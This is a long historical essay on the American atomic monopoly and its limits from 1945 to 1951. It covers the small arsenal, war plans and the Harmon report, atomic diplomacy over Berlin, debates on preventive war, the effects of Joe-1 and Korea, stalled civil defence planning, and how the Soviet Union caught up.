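Hewlett and Duncan (1972), in *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, write that the Commission inherited little more than the remnants of the wartime organisation in January 1947. It spent that year reviving Los Alamos and Sandia, the nearby base where engineers worked on assembling the bombs. In the spring of 1948 it tested three new designs in the Pacific, in the Sandstone series. These designs got more bombs out of the same material, which helps to explain the jump from 50 to 170 bombs. New reactors came too late to matter, since the first started up at Hanford in October 1949, two months after Joe-1.

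The United States was also short of the teams, aircraft and crews it needed to use its stored bombs. A well-trained team took two days to assemble a bomb, and the wartime teams had gone back to civilian life. The Army formed its first new assembly unit in August 1947, its second that December and its third in March 1948. Only specially modified B-29s could carry the plutonium bomb. Of the 65 that the Air Force had received, 32 were still in service at the start of 1948, all with one group at Roswell, New Mexico. Six crews were qualified to fly an atomic mission, and the Air Force had enough trained men to form another fourteen in an emergency. Up to a fifth of the Soviet cities on the target list were so far from any base that the crews could not have flown home.

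In October 1945 a board under General Carl Spaatz had already concluded that the bomb would remain bulky, expensive and scarce, and that only very heavy bombers could deliver it. According to an official history, *Building a Strategic Air Force* (Moody, 1995), General Ira Eaker, the deputy commander, warned that December that if the air generals named a single wing as the atomic force, Congress might decide that one wing was all the strategic air force the country needed. He preferred to prepare all the long-range bombers for atomic missions. The generals set up a specialised force of three groups anyway, and by 1948 only the group at Roswell had planes that could drop the bomb.

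Very few officials knew how small the arsenal was. Truman "looked grim and gray" when he found out in 1947, according to a witness quoted in American Diplomacy. Military planners then thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. Because the total was secret, few people could see that only thirteen were in store, or press for more reactors and crews. But secrecy might also have helped a bluff by hiding the shortage from Moscow.

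### Plans for a war

In all the American war plans of these years, war began with a Soviet offensive. Intelligence officers estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise as many as 245 divisions, 120 of them for Western Europe, where the United States had one division left by mid-1947. Under the early plans, American and British troops would give up the continent and retreat to the Pyrenees, and bombers would attack the Soviet Union from Britain, Okinawa and a third base in Egypt or at Karachi.

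Pincher, the first outline war plan, dates from 1946 and did not specifically call for atomic bombs. The plan of July 1947 called for 34 bombs, well over twice the number in existence, on 24 cities, with seven for Moscow. Trojan, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved in January 1949, called for 133 on 70 cities. The planners relied more and more on the bomb because demobilisation and tight budgets had left them with little else.

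In May 1948, after a briefing on a war plan called Halfmoon, Truman asked for an alternative without atomic bombs, arguing that a treaty might outlaw them or the American people might not allow their use. Forrestal, by then Secretary of Defense, told the chiefs in July to ignore the request. In September the National Security Council told the armed forces to plan for using atomic weapons but left the decision to use them to the president. When the chiefs approved a later plan, Trojan, the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force each admitted that their own service could not carry out its part.

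### The Harmon report

In October 1948 Forrestal asked the chiefs what the atomic offensive would achieve. They gave the question to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon of the Air Force. The officers delivered their answer on 12 May 1949 in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949).

They examined the first phase of Trojan, a series of mainly atomic attacks on 70 target areas over about 30 days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because the chiefs had assigned the chances of delivery to a separate study. On that basis, they expected the attack to reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short. Of the 28 million people in the target cities, as many as 2.7 million would die and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise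 harmed. The industrial loss would be permanent only if further attacks followed.

The committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. It predicted that bombing would convince most of the population that Soviet propaganda was true and make them more willing to fight, while a minority might hope for liberation. The attack would cause a psychological crisis, but the Allies would need armies and speed to exploit it. The bombing would not seriously impair the Red Army's first advance into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. Shortages of fuel and equipment would hamper Soviet forces only later, and the committee could not tell when because it did not know the size of their stockpiles.

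Harmon and colleagues still urged every reasonable effort to deliver as many bombs as possible. They called the advantages of early use "transcending" because nothing else could do serious damage so quickly. The Joint Chiefs agreed in general, but they thought the concentrated damage would slow Soviet recovery, and they described the psychological conclusions as informed opinion on an "abstruse and controversial matter".

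The chiefs were right that nobody could measure Soviet morale in advance, but the assumptions about delivery made the forecast too favourable to the bombers. An archive copy shows that Harmon and colleagues used a circular error probable of 3,000 feet, meaning that half the bombs would fall within that distance of the aiming point. In January 1949 Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, had ordered his crews to practise attacking an air base near Dayton, Ohio, at night and from combat altitude. In 303 simulated attacks, they missed by an average of about 10,000 feet. Their maps of Dayton dated from 1938 but were better than their maps of the Soviet Union.

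The report also gives an example of how secrecy affected planning. Its picture of a Soviet offensive rested on an intelligence estimate, and it quotes the officers who wrote that estimate as saying that nobody had told them the timing, scale or likely effect of the atomic attacks. They therefore had to predict the Soviet advance without considering the main weapon that the United States meant to use against it.

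### The bomb at the conference table

A weapon of little use in a war can still produce concessions if the other side fears it. The political economist Gar Alperovitz argued that Truman bombed Japan partly to impress Moscow, and called this "atomic diplomacy". American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* considers this argument overstated but agrees that Truman expected the bomb to bring a great geopolitical advantage.

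An advantage from the bomb is hard to find in the diplomacy of late 1945. The best candidate is Stalin's decision not to land troops on Hokkaido. On 16 August he asked for a Soviet occupation zone in the north of the island. Truman refused, and within a week Stalin had called off the landing. The timing fits, but Stalin had good reason to back down even without the bomb, because American forces were about to occupy Japan in strength and he would have been risking a clash with an ally over half an island.

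The bomb produced no visible diplomatic gains in Europe. Byrnes had counted on it at the London conference in September, which ended without progress. In Moscow that December, he gave ground and agreed to recognise the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria after token changes. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the American monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened. If Holloway is right, atomic pressure had some deterrent effect but made negotiation harder.

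### B-29s to Britain

The clearest attempt at atomic pressure came in 1948. On 24 June the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, and the Western powers began to supply the city by air. In mid-July the United States sent about 60 B-29s to bases in Britain. The government described the flights as routine training but left others to infer a nuclear threat, since a B-29 had dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

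None of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb, and the modified ones that could were still in New Mexico. The bombs were also in America, in the custody of the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and on 21 July Truman turned down Forrestal's request to hand them over to the military. Moody titles one part of his chapter on 1948 "The Hollow Threat".

The deployment did not end the blockade, which lasted another ten months. By the time Stalin lifted it on 12 May 1949, the airlift had fed the city through a winter and a Western counter-blockade was hurting the Soviet zone. The blockade had also helped bring about the West German state and the Atlantic alliance that it was probably meant to prevent. Each of these explains his decision better than the bombers, which had been in England since the previous summer.

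A more modest claim is that the bombers helped to protect the airlift. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes but did not set out to shoot them down, and fear of American retaliation may have been one reason. But Stalin had other reasons for restraint. He had chosen a blockade because it put pressure on the West without starting a war, and he had already shown this restraint for three weeks before the B-29s arrived. To credit the bombers, a historian would need Soviet evidence that Stalin considered attacking the airlift and decided against it because of them.

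The one lasting result of the deployment was that American bombers stayed in Britain, which had agreed to host them in peacetime. This gave Strategic Air Command the bases within range of Soviet targets that every war plan since Pincher had needed. The gain came from an ally and made a later threat more credible, but it had no effect on Moscow's position in 1948.

The monopoly also did not prevent the start of the blockade or the Communist takeover in Czechoslovakia that February. A threat to destroy cities was out of proportion to either, and Stalin could be fairly sure that Truman would not carry it out. The threat would have been most believable in response to an invasion of Western Europe. No invasion came, but that is poor evidence that the bomb prevented one because, as Moody notes, intelligence analysts often doubted that Stalin wanted a war at all. At most, the evidence supports the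 claim that the monopoly added to Soviet caution. It does not show that the bomb caused any Soviet concession between 1945 and 1949.

### The case for striking first

Some people concluded that the United States should stop hinting and use the monopoly outright. A *preventive war* is a war begun now because the attacker expects the enemy to be stronger later. An ultimatum threatens such a war in the hope of achieving the same aims without fighting.

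The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the best-known advocate of using the atomic monopoly to put pressure on the Soviet Union. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he argued that another world war fought with atomic weapons could destroy civilisation and that only an international government with a monopoly of force could prevent it. He wanted the West to invite the Soviet Union to join and, if Moscow refused, to apply whatever pressure was necessary, even at the risk of war. He was fairly sure that Moscow would give way. In April 1948 Winston Churchill privately told the American ambassador in London that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze their cities if they stayed.

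General Groves wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons, and would destroy the plants of any that tried. The Spaatz board had already listed "preventive or retaliatory action" among the air force's necessary capabilities. In September 1950 the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic installations in a week if ordered to.

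*A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg's study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954, gives the best account of why such ideas appealed to sensible people. It shows that many officials expected their nuclear advantage to lose its value whether or not they used it, which put them under pressure to use it while it lasted.

To use invented numbers, suppose a planner rates continued peace at 0, a war now at minus 50 and a later war against a nuclear-armed enemy at minus 100. If he thinks a later war is certain, he should fight now. If he thinks its chance is only 30 per cent, waiting averages minus 30, which is better than minus 50, so he should wait. At 50 per cent, the two choices are equal. A leader with a declining advantage can therefore persuade himself to attack an enemy from whom he wants nothing, just by coming to believe that a later war is likely.

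The calculation also depends on how bad a war now would be, and the advocates were badly informed about this. When Russell published his article, the United States had fewer than a dozen bombs. Even in 1949, the Harmon committee expected that if every bomb hit its target, the Soviet leadership would survive and the Red Army would still be able to take much of Western Europe. That makes a war now nearly as terrible as a war later. If the planner changes the value of a war now from minus 50 to minus 90, he needs to be more than 90 per cent sure of a later war before attacking makes sense. In a letter of May 1948, Russell accepted that Soviet troops would overrun Western Europe and do lasting damage there, but he still thought the war would be worth it. Western Europeans could be expected to disagree, and the American war plans depended on using their airfields.

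Groves's narrower idea, a strike against the atomic plants alone, would have needed fewer bombs. But it would also have required knowing where the plants were, and American intelligence knew little about that. A strike that missed some of them would have started the war without ending the programme.

Stalin could have answered an ultimatum by agreeing in principle and arguing about the details, leaving Truman to decide whether to kill a million people over the terms of inspection. He could also have refused outright. The United States would then have had to fight a war that its own planners thought it could not win quickly, or back down and lose whatever deterrent value the bomb had.

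Many Americans also rejected preventive war on moral grounds, and this objection mattered more than arguments about feasibility because it did not depend on the size of the arsenal. Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, the strategy paper his officials had written that spring, rejected a surprise attack because it would be repugnant to many Americans and was unlikely to make the Soviet leadership give in.

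The metaphor of a wasting asset only partly fits the years before 1949, because the American arsenal was growing fast even as the monopoly ran out, from 13 bombs to about 170 in two years. In 1946, when the United States was furthest ahead, it could hardly have carried out a threat, and by the time it could, the Soviet bomb was months away. Trachtenberg finds a similar pattern after the first Soviet test. American leaders were cautious during the winter of 1950–51, when they felt weak and expected rearmament to strengthen them, and they became more willing to take risks as their new forces arrived.

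### What Joe-1 changed, and what Korea changed

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, 300 days after Joe-1. The gap lets us separate, at least roughly, what the American government did because of the Soviet bomb from what it did because of the war.

The push to increase bomb production began before the first Soviet test, Joe-1. The Sandstone designs dated from 1948, and the Joint Chiefs had already asked for a further expansion, which Truman was having reviewed in the summer of 1949. He approved it in October, with Joe-1 as an additional argument.

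The decision on the hydrogen bomb owed much more to the Soviet test. The weapon would use an atomic explosion to trigger the fusion of light nuclei, and its supporters thought it might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Scientists had worked on the theory for seven years without giving it high priority. After Joe-1, officials argued fiercely over it. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met at the end of October and advised against a crash programme, but Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that work on the weapon would continue. The New York Review of Books points out that he chose the mildest wording available and then secretly ordered an all-out effort in March. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* credits the Soviet explosion with giving the project "major impetus", which is fair, since nothing else that happened that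 autumn explains the change.

On the same day in January, Truman ordered a review of American strategy in light of the Soviet bomb. The resulting report, NSC-68, written mainly by Paul Nitze of the State Department, reached him in April. NSC-68 warned that the Soviet Union might have 200 bombs by 1954 and called for a rapid build-up of conventional and atomic forces. It included no cost estimates. Truman asked for them and put off a decision.

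Before the Korean War, Truman had not been planning to spend more on defence. The Joint Chiefs had estimated that they needed $29 billion for fiscal 1950, far more than he would consider. His defence request for fiscal 1951, sent to Congress in January 1950, four months after he had announced the Soviet test, was about $13.5 billion, no higher than the year before. After the invasion of South Korea, Congress voted several additions that brought the fiscal 1951 total to about $48 billion. Truman adopted NSC-68 as policy in September 1950. Hewlett and Duncan connect the war with new production goals for fissile material and the choice of two large new sites, at Savannah River in South Carolina and Paducah in Kentucky.

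So Joe-1 changed which weapons the government wanted and what its strategists wrote, but most of the money came because of the Korean War. The two causes were partly linked, because Nitze's paper was ready when the war came and officials used it to argue that Korea was part of a wider Soviet challenge. Without Joe-1, the increase might have been smaller and gone mostly to the fighting in Asia. But in the 300 days between the Soviet test and the war, the bomb alone did not change the budget. Congress did not even pass its first civil defence law after the test until the war had begun. Moody reaches a similar view in studying the Air Force, finding that its leaders decided at the end of 1947 to build a strong atomic striking force but could not fulfil their plans until the Korean War.

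### Could it have come sooner?

The budget increase from about $13 billion to $48 billion proves that the American economy could have supported a much larger effort, but perhaps no president could have obtained one in 1946 or 1947, when voters wanted their soldiers home and their taxes cut. Even a Soviet atomic test was not enough to change the budget, so a forecast of one is very unlikely to have changed it.

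A bigger arsenal might not have helped much anyway. The Harmon committee doubted how much bombing could do to a large country with a large army, and another fifty bombs in 1947 would not have removed those doubts. Building bombs faster would also have made the Baruch Plan look even less sincere.

The government could still have made better use of what it had. The plutonium shortage does not explain why the first new assembly unit came two years after Hiroshima, or why only six crews were qualified at the beginning of 1948. Training more crews would have cost little, even under Truman's tight budgets. The official foreword to Moody's history credits LeMay, who took over Strategic Air Command in October 1948, with bringing it to a high state of readiness despite continued austerity. The command could presumably have started improving its readiness in 1946 if the few people who knew how poorly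 prepared the United States was to carry out its threat had told someone who could fix it.

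## 1945 to 1951: civil defence planned and postponed

The United States could prepare for a Soviet bomb without Stalin's agreement, and in early 1945 it still had an agency that could have led the work. The wartime Office of Civilian Defense had organised volunteers for fire-fighting, rescue and air-raid duty. Truman abolished it on 30 June 1945, sixteen days before the Trinity test, and named no successor agency. *U.S. Civil Defense Before 1950* (Jordan, 1966) shows that for the next three years military officers kept civil defence under consideration while the president's civilian staff took little interest in it.

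### Lessons from two cities

In August 1945 Truman asked the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a team of civilians and officers who had studied the air war over Germany, to study the air war against Japan as well. The Survey published its report on the atomic attacks, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, in June 1946.

The investigators found that shelter protected people. A few hundred people in Nagasaki's tunnel shelters survived, even close to the point beneath the explosion. At Hiroshima, people in a concrete building 3,600 feet from that point showed no signs of radiation sickness, while people in wooden buildings about as far away fell ill. The investigators judged that well-made concrete buildings could protect their contents at distances of about 2,000 feet or more. They estimated the extra cost of such buildings at 10 to 15 per cent, based on earthquake-resistant construction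 in California.

But most of the shelters had been empty. *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* records that the bomb fell on Hiroshima 45 minutes after the all-clear had sounded for an earlier alert, and that residents had learned to ignore small groups of planes. So shelters could protect people only if they were warned in time, and the warning system now had to treat even a single aircraft as a possible atomic attack.

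The third lesson was about dispersal. The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but killed about half as many people. The investigators attributed this mainly to the hills and open ground between Nagasaki's built-up areas. In Hiroshima, the big factories on the edge of the city escaped serious damage, but the hospitals in the centre were seriously damaged.

American cities looked at least as vulnerable. During the day Manhattan held 145,000 people per square mile, compared with 35,000 in the centre of Hiroshima. At most about 2 per cent of New York's nearly 600,000 buildings were blast-resistant. The investigators recommended shelters, evacuation plans, reserve stocks of medical supplies, and a national organisation with mobile fire and rescue units. They also wanted new factories and hospitals built away from crowded centres, and thought the Veterans' Administration could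 do this with its planned hospitals at no extra cost. They argued that the country had to start at once or the cost would become prohibitive, but warned that such measures would be "ineffectual palliatives" against a full and sustained attack.

### The Bull and Hopley reports

The Army was working on the same problem. In April 1946 the staff of its Provost Marshal General, the head of the military police, finished a confidential study proposing that the government start with the cheap steps of drawing up a plan, passing a law, tracking the threat and opening training schools. The government would then set up a skeleton organisation in the states and cities, and only then spend heavily on shelters and dispersal. The staff admired the British, who had started preparing for air raids in July 1935, four years before they needed the preparations.

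That November General Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, appointed a board under Major General Bull to settle the War Department's policy. The board heard 59 witnesses and reported in February 1947. It expected an enemy to hit many cities at once, so each would have to cope alone at first. Under its plan, households would help themselves, cities would run the fire and rescue services, and the states and the federal government would send mobile reserves. A small paid staff would maintain the organisation in peacetime, and volunteers would join as the danger grew. The board wanted a civilian agency under the Secretary of Defense to run the programme, which would leave the armed forces free to fight.

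The Bull report stayed secret for almost a year. Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, released it in February 1948 and hired Russell Hopley, the president of a telephone company, to continue the work. The board had wanted the military to go on planning only if the president or Congress gave it a mandate. Forrestal had neither mandate, but his memorandum of 27 March, *Office of Civil Defense Planning* (1948), directed the new office both to plan a national programme and to provide for its "establishment".

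*Civil Defense for National Security* (1948), better known as the Hopley report, proposed a national office with a small staff to lead and coordinate, while states and cities ran most of the operations. Hopley's staff of 49 at the Office of Civil Defense Planning produced it with well over a hundred outside specialists. The civil defence organisation would need about 15 million people in wartime, roughly one American in ten, most of them volunteers. It would also deal with floods, fires and other disasters in peacetime, which would give it practice and show the public that it was useful.

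More than 250 of the report's 301 pages describe posts and duties in state and local organisations. Jordan admires the detail but considers it a serious flaw that Hopley's staff described the finished organisation and hardly discussed how to build it. They drafted model laws for the states but published none for the federal office, so it was unclear where that office would get the authority to direct anybody.

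### Why Truman declined

Forrestal sent the report to the cabinet members concerned on 9 November 1948, told them he would publish it four days later, and asked for their comments by mid-December. The day before publication, Hopley's staff posted several hundred copies to state and city governments and other interested groups, about a month before the cabinet members' comments were due.

In early March 1949 Truman rejected the plan. He wrote that he saw no need for a permanent organisation "at this time" and that the government should plan for civil defence without running a full programme. He assigned the planning to the National Security Resources Board, a small civilian body that advised him on mobilising the economy for war.

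Civil defence was postponed partly because neither Truman nor his military advisers thought an air attack was close. The Finletter Commission, which advised Truman on air policy, had said in January 1948 that the Soviets could not produce a bomb before 1953 (Blanchard, 1986, *American Civil Defense 1945*).

The tight defence budget also contributed to the delay. The Army refused to take on civil defence because it expected to have to pay for it out of its existing funds. Civilian officials also doubted that the next war would be enough like the last to justify paying for a larger version of the wartime services.

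Many of them also suspected a military power grab. They thought the armed forces wanted an organisation for controlling civilian life in a war, and Forrestal's methods did not reassure them. Jordan found no document from the time of the decision that states the fear so bluntly, and infers it from private remarks and later conduct. In mid-1950, however, the Board's civil defence chief, Paul Larsen, listed eleven objections to the Hopley plan and put military control of civilian affairs first. The suspicion was understandable but exaggerated, since Hopley's staff had proposed a civilian office and wanted to call in troops only after local and state help had run out.

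Federal, state and city officials had also long quarrelled about who should be in charge. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and the first head of the wartime office, had dealt directly with other mayors and bypassed the state governments. The resulting row convinced federal officials that everything should go through the governors. But the mayors ran the fire brigades and hospitals, and their cities were the targets. They wanted instructions and money from Washington, and often got on badly with their own state governments.

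Truman had a reasonable case for planning first, and Jordan, who is otherwise critical of the administration, thinks its reasons were sound. But very little planning followed. The Resources Board had an acting chairman for more than sixteen months. In June 1949 it gave the largest part of the job, disaster relief after an attack, to the Federal Works Agency, four weeks before that agency was abolished in a reorganisation. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, about eight people at the Board were working on civil defence.

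### After Joe-1 and after Korea

Truman's announcement of the Soviet test set off a brief public outcry. In October 1949 John F. Kennedy, then a congressman, wrote to the president that he was shocked to find only one man working full-time on wartime disaster relief, and warned of an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The Board responded by sending the governors advisory bulletins encouraging them to plan but not to set up working organisations. When a congressional committee held hearings the next spring, Mayor Fletcher Bowron of Los Angeles complained that nobody had told the cities what to do. By May 1950 the Board's staff thought the pressure was easing.

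The Korean War revived public interest in civil defence, much more strongly than before. Jordan counted 506 items on civil defence in the *New York Times* between 1946 and 1950, and 366 of them appeared in the last six months. The change is too large to dismiss, even though one newspaper is a rough measure of public feeling and New York was unusually worried.

The Board had promised a national plan by 1 September 1950. In June, James Gobbel, the official responsible for the section on disaster relief, sent the Board fourteen questions. He asked who would pay, how the federal, state and local governments would divide the work, and what the policy was on shelters and evacuation. The Board replied in July but answered none of them, and a few weeks later his agency gave up the assignment. The Board then turned to Colonel Barnet Beers, an Army officer who had worked on all three earlier reports.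 He and his staff quickly produced a shorter version of the Hopley report, cutting its 208 closely printed pages on the various services to 70 more loosely printed ones. The government published it on 18 September as the national plan.

In November Chinese armies entered the war and drove the United Nations forces back. Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration on 1 December, and three weeks later the House passed a civil defence bill by 247 votes to 1. Truman signed the Federal Civil Defense Act on 12 January 1951. It let the new agency plan, train people, advise the states and pay half the cost of their equipment. Under a November draft, the federal government would have shared responsibility with the states, but Congress changed the text to place responsibility "primarily in the several States and their political subdivisions".

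Jordan calls the law a sop to the public from an administration that did not really expect the agency to succeed. He is persuasive about the haste and the weak federal role. His claim about motives is harder to reconcile with Truman's budget requests, which far exceeded what Congress would give.

### The money

In March 1951 the new agency made its first request, asking for $403 million as the first instalment of a programme costing about $3 billion. The request included $250 million for shelters. Officials would look for buildings that could already serve as shelters, strengthen others, and build new shelters where target cities still lacked them. Congress granted $31.75 million, or about 8 per cent of the request. It had voted about $48 billion for defence in the same fiscal year, so civil defence got about 66 cents for every $1,000 that went to the armed forces.

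The next two years were similar. By Blanchard's figures, Truman approved requests for more than $1.5 billion over three years, but Congress appropriated an average of about $50 million a year, roughly a tenth of what was requested.

By March 1951 the front in Korea was stabilising and the fear of a wider war had faded. The appropriations committees also used the new Act against the agency, arguing that if civil defence was mainly a state and local duty, the federal government should not buy "expensive things" such as shelters. The agency's officials argued their case badly. They could not tell the House committee exactly what $250 million would buy or how many lives it might save, yet they asked for the same sum again in each of the next two years. Their director, Millard Caldwell, a former governor with no background in civil defence, remarked that complete protection would cost $300 billion,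 more than six times the 1951 defence budget. This was an offhand guess about a programme nobody had proposed, but opponents treated it as the price of adequate protection and argued that spending a few million was therefore pointless.

Blanchard's criticism of the agency's performance is more credible because he was a civil defence planner himself and believed the programme could have saved many lives. Better witnesses would probably have got the agency more money, but not the full request, because the committees objected to the principle of federal shelters as well as to the arithmetic.

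### Dispersal, radar and the calendar

Some preparations take years however much money a government has. Industry could not move an existing steelworks, so dispersal in practice meant choosing safer sites for new plants. If industry built or replaced 4 per cent of its capacity each year, all of it in safer places, it would have dispersed only 16 per cent after four years.

The Bombing Survey had recommended dispersal in June 1946, and from 1947 the Resources Board was legally required to advise the president on relocating industry. But the Defense Production Act, the law that set guidelines for industrial dispersal, did not pass until September 1950. The subject was also politically awkward. In February 1950 Larsen told reporters that the government might move offices out of Washington or put them underground. Truman denied it, and Larsen had to retract his statement.

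The warning system was also slow to build, although volunteer observers were recruited quickly. In late June 1949 the military called for volunteers to watch for aircraft in ten north-eastern states, as part of an exercise that also used radar. By September it had 11,530 people at 539 posts, a little under half of what it wanted. Volunteers with binoculars could report bombers only once they were nearby. Radar could detect them much farther away, but a network needed sites, equipment, trained crews and telephone lines across a very long frontier. Britain took about four years to go from its first radar experiments in 1935 to a working chain of coastal stations in 1939. The Americans already had the technology in 1945 and could have skipped much of that research, but they had far more territory to cover.

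The table gives rough times from decision to effect.

| Measure | Time needed | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer aircraft observers in one region | About three months for half the posts | The 1949 exercise |
| Radar warning network | Two to four years | British experience, with less research and more territory |
| Trained local fire, rescue and medical services | About four years | British preparations from 1935 to 1939 |
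| The $3 billion civil defence programme | About seven years | Spending at the rate first requested |
| Industrial dispersal | Four years to move about a sixth of capacity | The invented replacement rate of 4 per cent a year |

To be ready by the first Soviet test, Joe-1, local civil defence services on the British timetable would have had to start in August 1945, the month of Hiroshima. No government was going to do that in a country celebrating peace, but the test was not the real deadline.

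### Was the time wasted?

In August 1949 the Soviet Union had no stockpile of atomic bombs, and its heavy bombers could reach American cities only on one-way missions. Jordan doubts that Stalin had any reason to send them. American officials expected the danger to become severe around 1954, when NSC-68 predicted the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs. If Truman had approved a programme in March 1949, its four years of work would have been finished in time. The same work begun in January 1951 would have lasted until 1955, even with full funding. On this view, the delay during the monopoly did no harm in 1949, but it left the country too little time to prepare in the early 1950s.

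The best defence of the delay is that a large shelter programme might have been obsolete soon after it was finished. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of a bomb's power, so a hydrogen bomb a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb would do the same damage ten times as far away and over a hundred times the area. The Hiroshima blast wrecked or badly damaged multi-storey brick buildings over 3.6 square miles. The hydrogen bomb would do so over 360 square miles, an area larger than New York City. A strong concrete building could protect its contents 2,000 feet from the Hiroshima bomb, but would have to be nearly four miles from the hydrogen bomb to do the same.

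The Soviet Union exploded a hydrogen weapon in 1953. Val Peterson, who ran civil defence under President Eisenhower, decided that cities were doomed in a nuclear attack and that people would have to evacuate them. Then an American test in March 1954 showed that radioactive fallout could kill across thousands of square miles, so people who had escaped the blast would still need shelter. According to Blanchard, one plan was to dig trenches beside the highways and cover them with tarpaper. If officials had built concrete shelters under city centres in 1948, the shelters would have lost much of their value within six years.

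Early civil defence work would still have kept some of its value after the hydrogen bomb arrived. Hydrogen bombs replaced atomic bombs gradually, so for some years city shelters would still have saved people from the smaller weapons. The thick walls that stopped radiation at Hiroshima also protect against fallout, if the building is far enough from the explosion to remain standing. A survey of existing basements and concrete buildings would have been cheap, and more useful after 1954 than before.

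Several other measures would have kept their value against larger bombs. Warning would still have been essential, since evacuation needs it at least as much as sheltering does. Medical supplies stored outside a city can survive even when its hospitals do not, and the little treatment Hiroshima's injured received depended partly on stocks moved out before the attack. Rescue teams from distant towns would have remained useful even if a whole city were destroyed. Dispersal is more doubtful. Moving a factory from the centre of a city to its suburbs would no longer have protected it, but spreading essential production across several regions would still have kept a single bomb from stopping it. An agreed division of authority and costs between Washington, the states and the cities would not have become obsolete.

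Yoshpe (1981), in *Our Missing Shield*, a history commissioned by the federal emergency agency, argues that American civil defence stayed marginal for thirty years mainly because presidents and Congress neglected it. Jordan and Blanchard also wrote for civil defence agencies, and historians writing for such agencies are likely to regret missed opportunities. Yoshpe also blames secrecy about nuclear effects and slowness in dropping outdated ideas, which would have hurt a larger programme as well.

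The charge that the government wasted these years holds for the cheap first phase of civil defence that the Provost Marshal's staff had set out in April 1946, but not for mass shelters. Congress refused to fund shelters even during the Korean War, so it would hardly have funded them in 1947. Truman could have ordered most of the first-phase work himself, and the Resources Board could have started on it in 1947. A few dozen competent people could have surveyed buildings, drafted a law and settled who was responsible for what, without assuming any particular date for the Soviet bomb. They could have spent several years on the fourteen questions that Gobbel asked in June 1950, when the Board had eleven weeks left before its own deadline.

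## 1945 to 1949: how the Soviet Union caught up

Stalin ordered an all-out atomic bomb project on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested a bomb four years and nine days later. The speed astonished the Americans, but the bomb was two years late by Soviet plans. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, had first given 1947 as the date. The historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the project, had to write to Stalin to say they could not meet it. Spies had already given Kurchatov the design of the American bomb, but he still lacked uranium and the plants to turn it into plutonium.

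### From a laboratory to an industry

Soviet physicists had made a good start before the German invasion of June 1941 stopped their work. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, working from a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published openly. In October 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet agent in London, passed on the MAUD report, a secret British study that found a bomb was feasible in two or three years. The Soviet government did nothing with it for about a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Beria suspected a trap.

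On 28 September 1942 Stalin ordered a study of whether a uranium bomb was possible. Kurchatov's Laboratory No. 2, founded in April 1943, began with 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). The laboratory had about 100 staff in 1944, and as late as May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only 400 more.

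The Soviet Union greatly expanded its atomic project after Hiroshima. An order in August 1945 put a Special Committee under Beria in charge of the whole project, and in January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, according to official figures cited by Holloway. *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project* (Chernyshev, 2025) gives 63,208 for the same year, presumably because it leaves out the miners and builders.

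The table sets the main Soviet steps beside the American ones.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | 2 December 1942 | 25 December 1946 | 4 years, 3 weeks |
| First production reactor | 27 September 1944 | 19 June 1948 | 3 years, 9 months |
| First plutonium delivered for bomb work | 2 February 1945 | February 1949 | 4 years |
| First test | 16 July 1945 | 29 August 1949 | 4 years, 6 weeks |

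The experimental reactor, F-1, stood in Moscow. The production reactor, "A", was at a new complex in the Urals, now called Mayak, where a chemical plant for separating the plutonium opened on 22 December 1948. The Soviet program stayed close to four years behind the American one throughout. The Soviets took 32 months to get from first reactor to first test, and the Americans took between 31 and 32, even though the Soviets had stolen plans and knew a bomb would work. The help they got from abroad seems to have roughly cancelled out the handicap of being a poorer country that had just lost some 27 million people.

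### What anyone could know

When the Americans used the bomb, they disclosed that it worked. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, calls this certainty an incalculable advantage. It probably helped Stalin more than it helped his physicists, since Kurchatov had concluded in 1942, after reading the MAUD report, that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. A government that knows a method works can also build factories before the laboratory results are in. The decree to build the Urals complex dates from 1 December 1945, more than a year before Kurchatov had a reactor running. The Americans had taken a similar gamble without knowing that the bomb would explode.

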